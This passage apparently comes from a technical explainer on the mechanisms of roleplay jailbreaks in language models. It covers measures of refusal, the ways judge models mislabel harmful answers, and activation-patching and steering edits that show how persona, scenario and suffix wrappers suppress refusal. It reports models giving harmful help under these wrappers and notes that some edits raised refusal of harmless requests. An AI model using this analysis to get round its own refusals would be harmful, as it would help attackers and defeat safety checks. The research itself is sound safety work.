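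Both measures require someone to choose the tokens. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids that by comparing the whole first-token distribution. With $p$ the distribution after the plain, refused request and $q$ the one after the edited jailbreak,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The value is zero when the two distributions match. The drawback is that it responds to every difference, including ones unrelated to refusal. This matters for a wrapper with output instructions, since a requested format can change the first word of an answer whether or not the model would refuse.

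*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses KL divergence to choose patches. It counts refusal as restored if the model's first token after patching matches its first token in response to the plain request. This test is unreliable when the refusal and the jailbroken answer already begin with the same token, which happened in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B (10.0%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%). The problem was rare for most jailbreak types but very common for a few.

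They describe two such failures. In one, the model first refused and then gave a second answer that complied. In the other, the prompt asked for several numbered pieces of writing with the harmful one in the middle, so the answer began with the Roman numeral "I", the same token as the "I" of "I cannot". In both cases, the answer counts as a refusal under this measure before any edit, and the KL divergence is already so small that a patch can reduce it only a little.

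Kumar and Ahuja also generated full answers for 50 Llama samples and scored them with the HarmBench classifier, an automated judge of harmful answers. Their method still outperformed the two alternatives at every layer. This supports using the first token to compare methods, but it doesn't show that the first token is enough to classify each response correctly.

Using more of the output does not by itself solve the problem. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) computed an aggregate score from the logits that is positive when compliance outweighs refusal. The score was positive for 92.3% of successful jailbreaks, but also for 49.7% of failed ones. For roleplay, there is also no obvious way to distinguish PS from SU by measuring the model's tendency to refuse, because their refusal rates match and the difference is in what the model writes afterwards. First-token measures are useful for deciding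 where to look, but attribution needs complete answers.

### Word-matching screens

The quickest way to score answers is to search for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Chowdhury and colleagues used such a screen for three of the four models in their original comparison of plain and fully wrapped requests. It checks for 20 refusal patterns in the first 1,500 characters and 11 patterns of procedural content anywhere in the answer. An answer with a refusal phrase still counts as a non-refusal if it has at least two procedural patterns and at least 120 words, so the screen correctly classifies some answers that refuse and then comply.

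Phrase-matching screens tend to miss real refusals more often than they flag false ones. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a common phrase list with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. When the list flagged a refusal, it was right 93.0% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language. Phrase matching does better on simpler material. On XSTest, a set of safe requests that look unsafe, Joad and colleagues found that it agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, while a trained classifier agreed on 96.3%. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) attributes one of its own mismatches to phrase matching's dependence on formulaic refusals, which models without instruction tuning don't reliably produce. A refusal written in character could be missed for the same reason.

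The roleplay study probably contains a large error of this type. On plain AdvBench requests, the screen gave Gemma-2-9B a refusal rate of 52.7%, while a judge model in the eight-construction study gave it 98.8%. Comparing these figures does not directly test the screen, because they come from separate generations and different numbers of requests. But the judge found harmful help in only 0.5% of Gemma's plain responses, so the responses that the screen did not count as refusals were probably unrecognised refusals or harmless text. The 41.0% quoted earlier as the lowest plain refusal rate is also a screen result for Gemma, on HarmBench, where the judge's figure was 67.4%. The fall in refusals under roleplay may therefore be larger for Gemma than the original comparison suggests.

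### Judge models

A judge model reads the request and the full answer and assigns a label according to written instructions. This requires an extra model call per response, but it is the only one of these methods that can separate HC from "other". In the roleplay study, the judge saw the original request and the answer but not the wrapper, so the wrapper's own text could not influence the label, though any fictional or professional style in the answer still could.

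Style is a known cause of labelling error. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges label the same 900 responses to jailbreaks as refusing, evasive, compliant or gibberish. Depending on the judge, the share of non-refusals ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, and the share labelled compliant from 1.0% to 24.8%. Llama-3.1-8B labelled none of a second set of 900 responses compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them because most were clear refusals.

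The small judges mostly labelled compliant answers as evasive, especially answers in a fictional or historical style. The reference judge labelled 26 answers to fictional prompts in the first set as compliant. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B labelled none of these as compliant, while a larger judge, gpt-oss-20b, labelled all 26 as compliant.

This is a problem for attribution because errors of this kind depend on the component being tested. Suppose a judge labels a fraction $s$ of truly harmful answers as HC, and a fraction $f$ of all other answers. If the true rate is $H$, the measured rate is

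$$H_{\text{measured}} = f + (s - f)H.$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for every construction, and $s$ is larger than $f$, each addition, interaction and Shapley share shrinks by the factor $s - f$, but the signs and rankings stay the same. But if the scenario makes answers read like fiction and the judge then misses more of the harmful ones, $s$ falls only where the scenario is present. The scenario would then appear to add less HC and more "other" than it really does, while its effect on refusals stayed the same. The shares above have this pattern, so judge error could explain part of the scenario's 8 points of "other".

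The later experiments have some protection against this. Under their rubric, narrative or third-person wording is not a reason to label an answer "other", and their judge was a variant of Qwen3.8-27B, a model that passed Bin Safi's check for this failure. But the eight-construction labels come from earlier judges. Having people read a sample of the "other" responses to PS prompts would show how much harmful help those judges missed.

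Judges can also err in the opposite direction. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four safety judges did only slightly better than chance on average when compared with human labels on 6,642 responses to attacks on four models. This partly reflects the sample, which contains only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful and so leaves out clear refusals, which are easy to judge. The result still shows that judges are poor at separating real harmful help from answers that resemble it. The paper proposes multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the fraction of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed harmful answers. A component study would need to estimate precision separately for each construction.

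Refusal labels seem more dependable than harm labels. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge sorted responses into helping, deflecting and refusing, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human reviewers (kappa of 0.89 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Agreement on whether harm was involved was much lower, at 0.56 and 0.50. Refusal labels still depend on the rubric. Bin Safi reports that later decisions about one judge's borderline cases raised its non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, while its compliance rate barely changed.

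### Testing how much the labels matter

The judges in the eight-construction study marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses as uncertain, and 8,001 of those had the label HC. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the labels but calculated how far each result could move if those labels were wrong. To find the lowest possible effect of adding a component, they counted every uncertain response with the component as non-HC and every uncertain response without it as HC. They did the reverse to find the highest possible effect. The table gives their results for all four models, in percentage points of HC.

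| Effect | Saved labels | If every "other" label can change | If uncertain labels can change too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario added to U | +38.4 | +30.3 to +47.7 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
| Suffix added to S | +53.7 | +38.3 to +63.0 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Persona added to SU | +12.4 | +3.1 to +26.0 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| Scenario–suffix interaction, no persona | +35.0 | +11.4 to +51.8 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| Scenario–suffix interaction, with persona | −9.2 | −41.8 to +12.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

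The two large additions stay positive even in the worst case, but either interaction can change sign, and so can the effect of adding the persona. Interactions are more sensitive to labeling errors because they combine four constructions, each with its own ambiguous labels. The worst case is very unlikely, since it requires every doubtful label to be wrong in the direction that weakens the result most. The positive interaction without the persona stays positive if only the "other" labels change, whatever they change to. Like the comparison in odds, this is a reason to trust it more than the negative one.

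For the internal edits in Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues asked how many labels of any kind would have to change to erase an effect. Each comparison has 258 edited and 258 unedited responses, so changing one label moves the result by at most $100/258 \approx 0.39$ points. Replacing the outputs of three attention heads linked to the scenario lowered HC by 56.2 points, so at least 145 of the 516 labels would have to change. Editing an MLP linked to the suffix lowered HC by 33.3 points, which would take at least 86 changes to erase, and editing a group of suffix heads lowered it by 29.5 points, which would take at least 76. Copying the suffix heads' outputs in the opposite direction raised HC by only 1.2 points, which three changed labels could erase.

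Scattered mistakes are unlikely to remove the three large effects. A consistent bias could in principle produce enough errors to do so, as Bin Safi's small judges did, but it would have to affect edited and unedited answers differently. These edits also raised refusal by 35 to 63 points, and judges recognise refusals best.

None of these calculations estimates how often the judges were wrong. That error rate is unknown because Chowdhury and colleagues had no representative human audit of the final labels. An audit would need samples from every construction, including responses labelled as refusals or "other", because checking only the HC labels would not reveal harmful answers that the judges had missed.

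### What to report

A component study should report refusal, HC and "other" side by side for every construction, along with the number of uncertain labels. Bin Safi recommends publishing the full class counts, the exact judge and the wording of the rubric, none of which requires new experiments. A near-empty HC column next to a large "other" column is a reason to read some of the answers. It is also worth running a second judge from a different model family on the same responses and recalculating the component shares with its labels.

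A first-token measure can narrow down the candidate locations for patching. Testing the edits that matter then requires full answers and a separate check for incoherent text, because an edit that breaks the model also lowers HC.

The wording of an attribution should reflect how well it holds up when labels change. With the suffix present, the scenario raised HC by 38.4 points, and by at least 9.9 however the "other" and uncertain labels are changed, so this effect can be stated plainly. The interaction with the persona present is estimated at −9.2 points under the saved labels, but its sign is unresolved. The ranking of the components also needs careful wording, because it depends on the measure. The scenario leads by almost 9 points on lost refusals, while the suffix leads by less than 4 on HC, a gap that a modest bias in the HC labels could close.

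## Pairing the runs and choosing where to patch

Tracing the scenario's effect inside the model requires two runs on the same request, one with the scenario and one without, such as SU and U. Any difference between their activations comes from adding the scenario. This includes any effect of the extra length, as well as indirect effects, since the model may process the suffix differently after a scenario.

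### Choosing the donor and the recipient

Chowdhury and colleagues copy activations only between constructions of the same request. To remove the scenario's effect, they use U as the donor and SU as the recipient. The model then answers a prompt that contains the scenario, but some of its states come from a run without it. They compare this answer with the model's unedited answer to the same SU prompt, generated with the same settings. To insert the scenario's effect, they swap donor and recipient.

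They used patching to study five of the twelve additions. Two add the scenario to a prompt that has the suffix (U → SU and PU → PSU), two add the suffix to a prompt that has the scenario (S → SU and PS → PSU), and one adds the persona to both (SU → PSU). These five let them compare the scenario and the suffix with and without a persona. These are not the five additions with the largest effects. In the three-model averages, for example, adding the scenario to the persona alone has a larger effect than three of the five, but they did not patch it.

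The most detailed experiments use U → SU and S → SU. Both additions end in SU, so removing the scenario and removing the suffix start from the same prompt and unedited answer, which makes the two edits easier to compare.

Copying activations between U and SU keeps the harm constant, so it traces what the scenario changes. Arditi and Obeso instead patched from harmful into harmless requests, which traced how the model responds to harm.

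Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using prompts that differ only slightly for exploring, because small differences show what each part of the model responds to. They recommend larger differences for confirming a hypothesis.

By that standard, a whole scenario is a large difference. It changes the setting, the fictional framing and the punctuation around the request at once, so patching between U and SU cannot separate their effects.

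### When the prompts differ in length

Removing a component moves every later token to an earlier position. Suppose the scenario puts 20 tokens before the request. The 30th token of SU might then be the last word of the request, while the 30th token of U is somewhere in the suffix. Copying the state at that position from U into SU would replace a state about the request with a state about the output format. The scenario's own tokens have no counterpart in U.

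Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem by patching only the assistant-start tokens. Every construction ends with the same assistant-start tokens, so they copy the state at each one onto its counterpart in the other prompt. The tokens sit at different positions in the two prompts, but this should do little harm because these models use the distance between tokens when they compute attention and don't add a position marker to each state.

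However, the patch does not show how the scenario's effect reached those tokens. It is also incomplete, because it leaves the scenario's own tokens unchanged. If the patch replaces the states after block 15, attention in later blocks can read the scenario tokens again and restore some of what the patch removed. The same can happen as the model generates the rest of its answer. A weak patching effect therefore doesn't show that the scenario works somewhere else.

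Another solution is to swap one role for another of the same length. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave small models a student persona, such as "good student" or "Asian student", and asked them multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. The personas differed by a single token, so every other token kept its position. For each of ten pairs of personas, they selected the questions that the model answered correctly as one persona and incorrectly as the other, then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one.

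In Llama 3.2 1B, patching the MLPs in layers 1–3 and the attention modules in layers 9–11 produced the largest improvements. Patching the first MLP at the persona token alone worked almost as well as patching it at every token, but the same patch in later layers had very little effect. The early MLPs had no direct effect on the output. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs turn the persona word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use to influence the answer.

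Part of this result is unsurprising, because copying the earliest states at the only token that differs is nearly the same as changing the word itself. The effect on behaviour was also tiny, with an average difference of 0.0027 in the probability of the correct answer between students with negative and positive attributes. The model was therefore probably close to undecided on the selected questions.

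*How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a longer role description. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, played a search assistant and judged whether a document was relevant to a query. The description had slots for an adjective, a modal verb and an adverb, and always had the same number of tokens. Filling the slots with positive words such as "expert" or negative ones such as "clumsy" gave 300 roles of each kind. The choice of words had a large effect on ranking quality, which varied from 0.094 to 0.555 across the negative roles on one benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1.

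They copied activations from a run with a positive role into one with a negative role, using ten pairs of roles and 100 examples. They then calculated how much of the difference between the roles each patch recovered:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{negative}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{positive}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{negative}}}$$

Here LD is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, with "Yes" and "No" as the two options. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it recovered the whole difference.

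Patching the residual stream worked best at the role's tokens in the early layers and at the last token in the later layers. It also worked to some extent at the tokens of the task instruction in the middle layers. Patching the query or the document did almost nothing, even though both came after the role and could have picked up information from it. Swapping the query and the document made little difference.

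This pattern supports patching the last tokens of the prompt when patching a later layer. It also suggests that a role can change the answer without much change in how the model represents the material it is judging. A persona in a jailbreak might work the same way and leave the model's representation of the harm mostly intact, although judging relevance is a very different task from deciding whether to refuse.

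A third solution is to resample the component's tokens by replacing them with the same number of other tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda do this in an invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. If the second prompt consists of random words, patching can find these parts, but it doesn't show which part depends on which word. Replacing only "Nobel" or only "Peace" would show that.

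In a roleplay study, the experimenter could replace the scenario with harmless filler to control for prompt length. Filler written in ordinary prose would also be closer to the model's usual input than random words would be.

| Solution | Tokens available for patching | What the patch compares |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only the assistant-start tokens | The last few before the answer | The component with its absence |
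| Exchange words in the role | All tokens | One role with another |
| Resample the component | All tokens | The component with its replacement |

Kumar and Ahuja instead match individual tokens between the two prompts. To measure what a component adds, a run with the component should be compared with a run without it, which favours patching at the assistant-start tokens. The other two solutions are better for following an effect through the prompt.

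### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

Chowdhury and colleagues also had evidence that the assistant-start tokens were a promising place to edit. They separated the refusal reversals (the reversed group) from the requests that the model refused both with and without the wrapper (the retained group).

For each group, the researchers averaged the model's states over the tokens of the request and over all the harmful requests. They did the same for the matched benign requests and subtracted one average from the other to get the harmful–benign contrast, one vector for each block. Because the paired requests share a topic and format, much of the contrast should reflect the harm. The researchers wrote the benign requests by hand without independent validation, and they report two faulty pairs among the 520 for AdvBench, probably too few to affect the averages much.

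The plain prompts give a reference contrast $r$, and the wrapped prompts give a contrast $\delta$ to compare with it:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}}^{\text{plain}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}^{\text{plain}}, \qquad \delta = \mu_{\text{harmful}}^{\text{wrapped}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}^{\text{wrapped}}.$$

The score is the length of $\delta$ along the direction of $r$, as a fraction of the length of $r$:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2},$$

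where $\langle \delta, r \rangle$ is the dot product. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator for numerical stability.) A score of 1 means that the contrast is as strong along this direction as it was without the wrapper, and 0 means that none of it remains there.

Harmfulness retention (HR) is this score at the request's tokens. Refusal transfer (RT) is the same score at the assistant-start tokens, with the reference contrast also measured there.

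As an illustration, suppose that states have only two dimensions and that the reference contrast is $(10, 0)$ in both places. With the wrapper, the contrast is $(8, 6)$ at the request and $(1.2, 1.6)$ at the assistant start. Then

$$\mathrm{HR} = \frac{8 \times 10 + 6 \times 0}{100} = 0.8, \qquad \mathrm{RT} = \frac{1.2 \times 10 + 1.6 \times 0}{100} = 0.12.$$

The real scores on AdvBench are similar. The table gives averages over the last quarter of each model's blocks:

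| Model | HR, reversed | HR, retained | RT, reversed | RT, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The contrast at the request is about equally strong whether or not the model goes on to refuse, but at the assistant start it is two to three times as strong when the model refuses. HarmBench shows the same pattern, with RT of 0.17–0.25 for reversed refusals and 0.35–0.40 for retained ones. Qwen3-14B has an RT of only 0.07 on AdvBench, but it never refused a wrapped request, so there is no retained group to compare.

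Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern, in which the contrast stays strong at the request and weakens where the answer begins, safety-relay attenuation. They present it as a description of the measurements and do not claim to have found the mechanism connecting the two places.

RT is only 0.26–0.30 even when the model still refuses, so most of the contrast at the assistant start disappears inside the wrapper whether or not the model refuses. There is also no single level of RT below which the model stops refusing. In Llama, RT is 0.26 for requests with a reversed refusal in the historical wrapper, but 0.15 for requests that the model still refuses in the military one. The 0.15 figure comes from only five requests, but it is a reason not to use RT to predict individual responses.

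Small groups and separate reference contrasts could have produced the difference between reversed and retained refusals. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a common reference, calculated from other requests, and excluded wrappers with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 retained refusals. RT remained higher for retained refusals by 0.22 to 0.45, and all 18 confidence intervals excluded zero. These checks share many of the same requests, so they aren't 18 independent confirmations. The missing system message in wrapped prompts could also explain the difference, but Gemma shows the same pattern and had no system message in either condition.

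### Size and direction

A low score can mean that the contrast has shrunk, that it has turned away from the reference, or both. The score is the product of two quantities:

$$\rho = q\,c, \qquad q = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert}, \qquad c = \cos(\delta, r).$$

In the illustration, the contrast at the request keeps its full length of 10 but changes direction somewhat, so $q = 1$ and $c = 0.8$. At the assistant start, its length falls to 2, so $q = 0.2$. With $c = 0.6$ there, the product is again 0.12.

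For reversed refusals on AdvBench, the contrast at the request keeps 88–99% of its length in the three models, with a cosine of 0.81 to 0.83. At the assistant start it keeps only 17–29%, with a cosine of 0.35 to 0.53. The contrast both shrinks and changes direction, but the shrinking is more closely linked to behaviour. In all 20 combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper, the contrast was shorter relative to its reference for reversed refusals than for retained ones, while its cosine was lower in only 13.

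A probe can still tell harmful requests from benign ones when the average states for the two kinds of request have moved closer together, so a shorter contrast does not mean that the model has lost the information.

### Why HR and RT would differ anyway

Part of the gap between HR and RT follows from the architecture. Only text before the request, such as the persona and the start of the scenario, can change the request's states. The suffix comes after the request, so it can lower RT but not HR. In a prompt with only the suffix added, HR would be exactly 1, however harmful the response. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore treat the gap as a difference between two positions with different context, not as proof that information failed to pass from one to the other.

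Because the harmful and benign prompts use different words in the request, the model's states there will differ. A high HR may partly reflect this difference in vocabulary, so it is weak evidence that the model still recognises the harm. The tokens at the assistant start are identical in both prompts, so any contrast there must come from earlier text.

The other reason concerns the late blocks, where the last token's state is close to the model's prediction of the first word. Without a wrapper, the model refuses harmful requests and answers benign ones normally. When the wrapper succeeds, it answers both normally, so the contrast would shrink along the direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers, even if nothing else had changed. RT may therefore partly measure just the fact that the model stopped refusing. It must also measure something else, because otherwise it would be close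 to 1 whenever the model still refused.

Comparing reversed and retained refusals avoids the first problem, because both groups have the wrapper's text in the same places. The result is still only a correlation, but it gives a reason to edit the assistant-start tokens to test whether the states there affect refusal.

### Other evidence on where refusal arises

Earlier work also points to the end of the prompt as a place to patch. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states there cluster by the response the model is about to give. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region for safety decisions, and that this makes them vulnerable to simple attacks.

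Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, copied states from a harmful request into a harmless one with the same structure and checked whether the model refused. When they patched one token across three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.2-3B, the refusal rate peaked above 60% immediately after the harmful word, compared with about 30% at the last token of the prompt.

When Hu and colleagues patched six tokens at once, patching at the end of the prompt went from less effective to slightly more effective than patching at the earlier position. They attribute this to the short test prompts, in which a six-token window at the end also covers the tokens just after the harmful word. They conclude that the model builds its refusal in the middle of the prompt and that the last token carries a weakened version.

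They also compared two attack detectors on Llama-3.1-8B. The first used states from many tokens and layers, and it flagged all the prompts from AutoDAN, an automated method that writes readable jailbreaks. The second projected the last token's state onto a fixed refusal direction and flagged 18% of them. This is consistent with a warning signal that is present earlier in the prompt and fades by the end. However, the first detector was also a more flexible classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

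Despite these results, the assistant start could still be the right place to study a roleplay wrapper. Hu and colleagues added harm to a harmless prompt, and the natural place to do that is at the harmful word. A patch there can also affect all the later tokens. The roleplay study instead measures how added text weakens the response to a harm present in both runs.

Patching at the position just after the harmful word cannot measure the suffix's effect. The text up to that point is the same in S and SU, so the states are identical and copying them changes nothing. As a check, Hu and colleagues patched the identical words before the harmful one and found no effect. The suffix's effect must arise after the request, where the assistant-start tokens are among the few that both prompts share. For the scenario, the request's states differ between U and SU, so patching them would be informative,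 but Chowdhury and colleagues edited only the assistant-start tokens.

Studies also disagree on whether jailbreaks leave the harm signal intact. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured the signal at the end of the instruction and found that successful jailbreaks reduced it substantially in most models. Jailbreak text that comes after the request can affect the signal at that position, but not at the request tokens used for HR. The type of attack also seems to matter. One persona jailbreak reduced the signal less, yet succeeded 96.88% of the time on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that persona framing suppresses refusal and leaves the harm signal in place.

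The result also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal are most alike around layer 12 and separate in the late layers. They took their main measurements at layer 27. The two signals would have been hard to tell apart near layer 12.

Their measurements during generation suggest another limit. In the first 32 tokens of answers to persona attacks, both the harmfulness and refusal signals returned strongly, but the model kept answering. Edits at the assistant start test what leads the model to begin answering, but they don't explain why it fails to stop once these signals return.

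### Which way to copy

Copying from U to SU and copying from SU to U are different tests, and one can succeed where the other fails. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with an example in which two parts of a network, A and B, feed into a third, C. The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted prompt does not.

In an AND gate, C produces the behaviour only if both A and B are active. Copying A from the clean run into the corrupted one has no effect, because B is still inactive. Copying A from the corrupted run into the clean one stops the behaviour. In an OR gate, either A or B is enough. Copying A from the clean run into the corrupted one produces the behaviour, and copying A from the corrupted run into the clean one has no effect, because B is still active.

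Copying from clean to corrupted, or denoising, tests whether the copied states are sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying from corrupted to clean, or noising, tests whether the original states were necessary for it. If the behaviour is harmful compliance caused by the scenario, SU is the clean prompt, even though it is the one with the jailbreak:

| How A and B produce compliance | Copy A from SU into U | Copy A from U into SU |
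|---|---|---|
| Both are needed (AND) | No change | Compliance stops |
| Either is enough (OR) | Compliance appears | No change |

An experimenter who only inserted the scenario's states would miss both parts of an AND gate, and one who only removed them would miss both parts of an OR gate. Patching A alone in both directions can distinguish the two gates. In a real model, patching usually changes the rate of compliance, and the size of the change differs between the two directions.

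Whether states count as "necessary" or "sufficient" depends on which behaviour the experimenter wants to explain. If a patch from U into SU changes compliance to refusal, it shows that the scenario's states were necessary for compliance and that the states from U were sufficient to restore refusal. Both descriptions are correct, so a report that uses either word should also name the behaviour and the direction of copying.

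Sufficiency also depends on the rest of the prompt. If copying states from SU into U produces compliance, those states are sufficient when the suffix is present, but they might do nothing to a plain request. Sufficiency is easier to achieve in late layers. In the Nobel example, restoring the final neuron alone brings back the answer "Prize", because its value already reflects everything the earlier parts did. Similarly, copying all the assistant-start states after the last block would just give the recipient the donor's first word.

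Poonia and Jain, Wang et al., and Hu et al. patched in the direction that tests sufficiency. Hu et al. note that their experiments therefore don't identify which parts of the model are necessary. Chowdhury et al. patched in both directions and found that removing a component's effect generally changed responses more than inserting it.

Compensation can hide an effect even when the experimenter copies activations in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that take over when another head stops working, and cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. Removing the original head would then show only about 30% of its normal contribution. An experimenter who suspects that two components can replace each other can test this directly by removing both at once and checking whether the effect is larger than the sum of the effects of removing each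 alone.

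## Editing the model's state just before it answers

Chowdhury and colleagues edited the assistant-start states in three main ways: copying in the states from a matched run, adding the average difference between two constructions, or adding back the harmful–benign contrast that the wrapper had weakened. They applied each edit to all the assistant-start tokens after a single block, before the model wrote anything.

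### Copying the states of one request

Take request $i$ in the SU construction, and let $h_{i,t}^{SU}$ be the state of assistant-start token $t$ after the chosen block. With U as the donor, removing the scenario's effect means setting

$$\tilde{h}_{i,t}^{SU} = h_{i,t}^{U}$$

for every assistant-start token, where the tilde marks an edited state. This is activation patching in the strict sense, because every copied value comes from a real run on a real prompt. There is no strength to choose, and each request gets its own edit. The method assumes that the later blocks can make normal use of a state from U while the scenario's tokens are still in the prompt.

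Chowdhury and colleagues used this edit to find promising blocks in Llama-3.1-8B, testing it on the development requests, roughly a quarter of the total, which they had set aside for choosing settings. Their results for all four models come from the mean-shift edit.

### Adding an average difference

The mean-shift edit uses averages where patching uses the states of one request:

$$v = \mu^{U} - \mu^{SU}, \qquad \tilde{h}_{i,t}^{SU} = h_{i,t}^{SU} + \alpha v.$$

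Here $\mu$ is the average state over the harmful development requests and the assistant-start tokens, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Every request and every assistant-start token receives the same vector.

Suppose each state is a single number, with an average of 10 in SU and 6 in U, so that $v = -4$. At strength 1, a state of 11 moves to 7, and the average moves to 6, as in U. At strength 2, the average moves to 2, as far below the U average as the SU average was above it. Chowdhury and colleagues used a strength of 2 for Llama, 2.5 for the two Qwen models and 4 for Gemma. Their edits therefore move the average well past the point that corresponds to removing the component.

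The method also assumes that a component moves the states of different requests in roughly the same direction. If the scenario moved half of them one way and half the other, the average difference could be close to zero even though the scenario affected every request. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors of this kind worked more reliably when the individual differences pointed in a similar direction to their average, while variation in the size of the differences mattered much less. An experimenter can check the assumption before editing anything by computing the cosine similarity between each request's difference and the average.

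Researchers usually call this kind of edit steering, but *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "activation patching" to four steering methods. Readers therefore have to check whether a "patching" result comes from copied states or from an added vector.

### Adding back the lost contrast

The repair edit uses the two assistant-start contrasts behind the refusal transfer (RT) score, $r$ without the wrapper and $\delta$ with it. Repair adds

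$$v_{\text{repair}} = r - \delta,$$

multiplied by a strength, to the states of wrapped harmful requests. In the earlier illustration, $r$ was $(10, 0)$ and $\delta$ was $(1.2, 1.6)$, so the repair vector is $(8.8, -1.6)$. Adding it once to the harmful states, and leaving the benign ones alone, restores the contrast to $(10, 0)$.

Repair compares the plain request with the full wrapper, so it can't show which component weakened the contrast. It is also hard to distinguish from adding a refusal direction. When RT is low, $\delta$ contains little of $r$, so the repair vector is mostly $r$ itself, which is built in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction.

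At the best block and strength for each wrapper, repair raised refusal to 100% in Llama with all four wrappers on both benchmarks. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, refusal at the best settings ranged from 71.1% to 100%. Results varied much more in Qwen3-14B, for which the search was incomplete. On AdvBench, its refusal rate rose by 99.2 percentage points with the red-team wrapper and by 0.2 points with the military one.

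Chowdhury and colleagues built the repair vectors from the same requests they tested them on, then picked the best of many combinations of block and strength. They treat this as a search for places to edit, so the 100% figure does not estimate how well repair would work on new requests.

They also ran the converse test on plain harmful requests, removing the part of each state that lay along the reference contrast. The models then refused less often, which suggests that this part also contributes to refusal when there is no wrapper.

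### The paired effect

The comparison between edited and unedited answers to the same prompt gives the paired effect. For harmful compliance (HC) over $N$ requests, it is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{HC}} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ \mathbf{1}\{\text{edited answer } i \text{ is HC}\} - \mathbf{1}\{\text{unedited answer } i \text{ is HC}\} \Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The result is in percentage points, and the same formula works for refusal.

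For example, Llama gave harmful answers to 185 of 258 requests in the red-team SU prompt. After a scenario edit at block 13, it gave harmful answers to 2, so the effect is $100 \times (2 - 185)/258 = -70.9$ points. The effect is a net change, so an edit that stopped ten harmful answers and caused ten others would have an effect of zero.

### Results in four models

The main test of the mean-shift edit used 258 AdvBench requests, none of which had been used to compute the vectors. Chowdhury and colleagues ran it with the military and red-team wrappers at two blocks per model, editing one block at a time. The table gives the average change in HC over these four conditions, in percentage points.

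| Component removed by the edit | Rest of the wrapper | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | U | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Task suffix | S | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Scenario | P and U | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Task suffix | P and S | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Persona | S and U | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Without a persona in the prompt, the scenario edit lowered HC by 13.2 to 71.7 points and the suffix edit by 10.9 to 35.0. All eight 95% intervals exclude zero, and all eight effects stay negative even if every "other" label changes. Refusal rose by nearly as much as HC fell, or slightly more, so the edits mostly turned harmful answers into refusals. (They also made some models refuse many more harmless requests.)

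With a persona, most of the effects are much smaller. The scenario edit still works well in Gemma, but its effect falls by about three quarters in Llama and disappears in Qwen3. Seven of the twelve effects with a persona could change sign if the "other" labels were wrong.

These small effects don't show that the components stop mattering once there is a persona. In the behavioural averages across the three models, adding the suffix to a prompt that already had a persona and a scenario still raised HC by about 30 points. The suffix may act through other blocks or tokens in that prompt, or the persona may keep the model complying after the edit.

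A simpler explanation for the near-zero persona effects in the Qwen models is that, with these two wrappers, both models gave harmful answers more often without the persona than with it. For Qwen2.5 and the military wrapper, HC was 97.3% in SU and 86.8% in PSU. An edit that removed the persona's effect should therefore have raised HC slightly rather than reduced it.

### How much the block and the wrapper matter

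The averages conceal large differences between conditions. For Llama, the four results behind each average without a persona are as follows, again in percentage points of HC:

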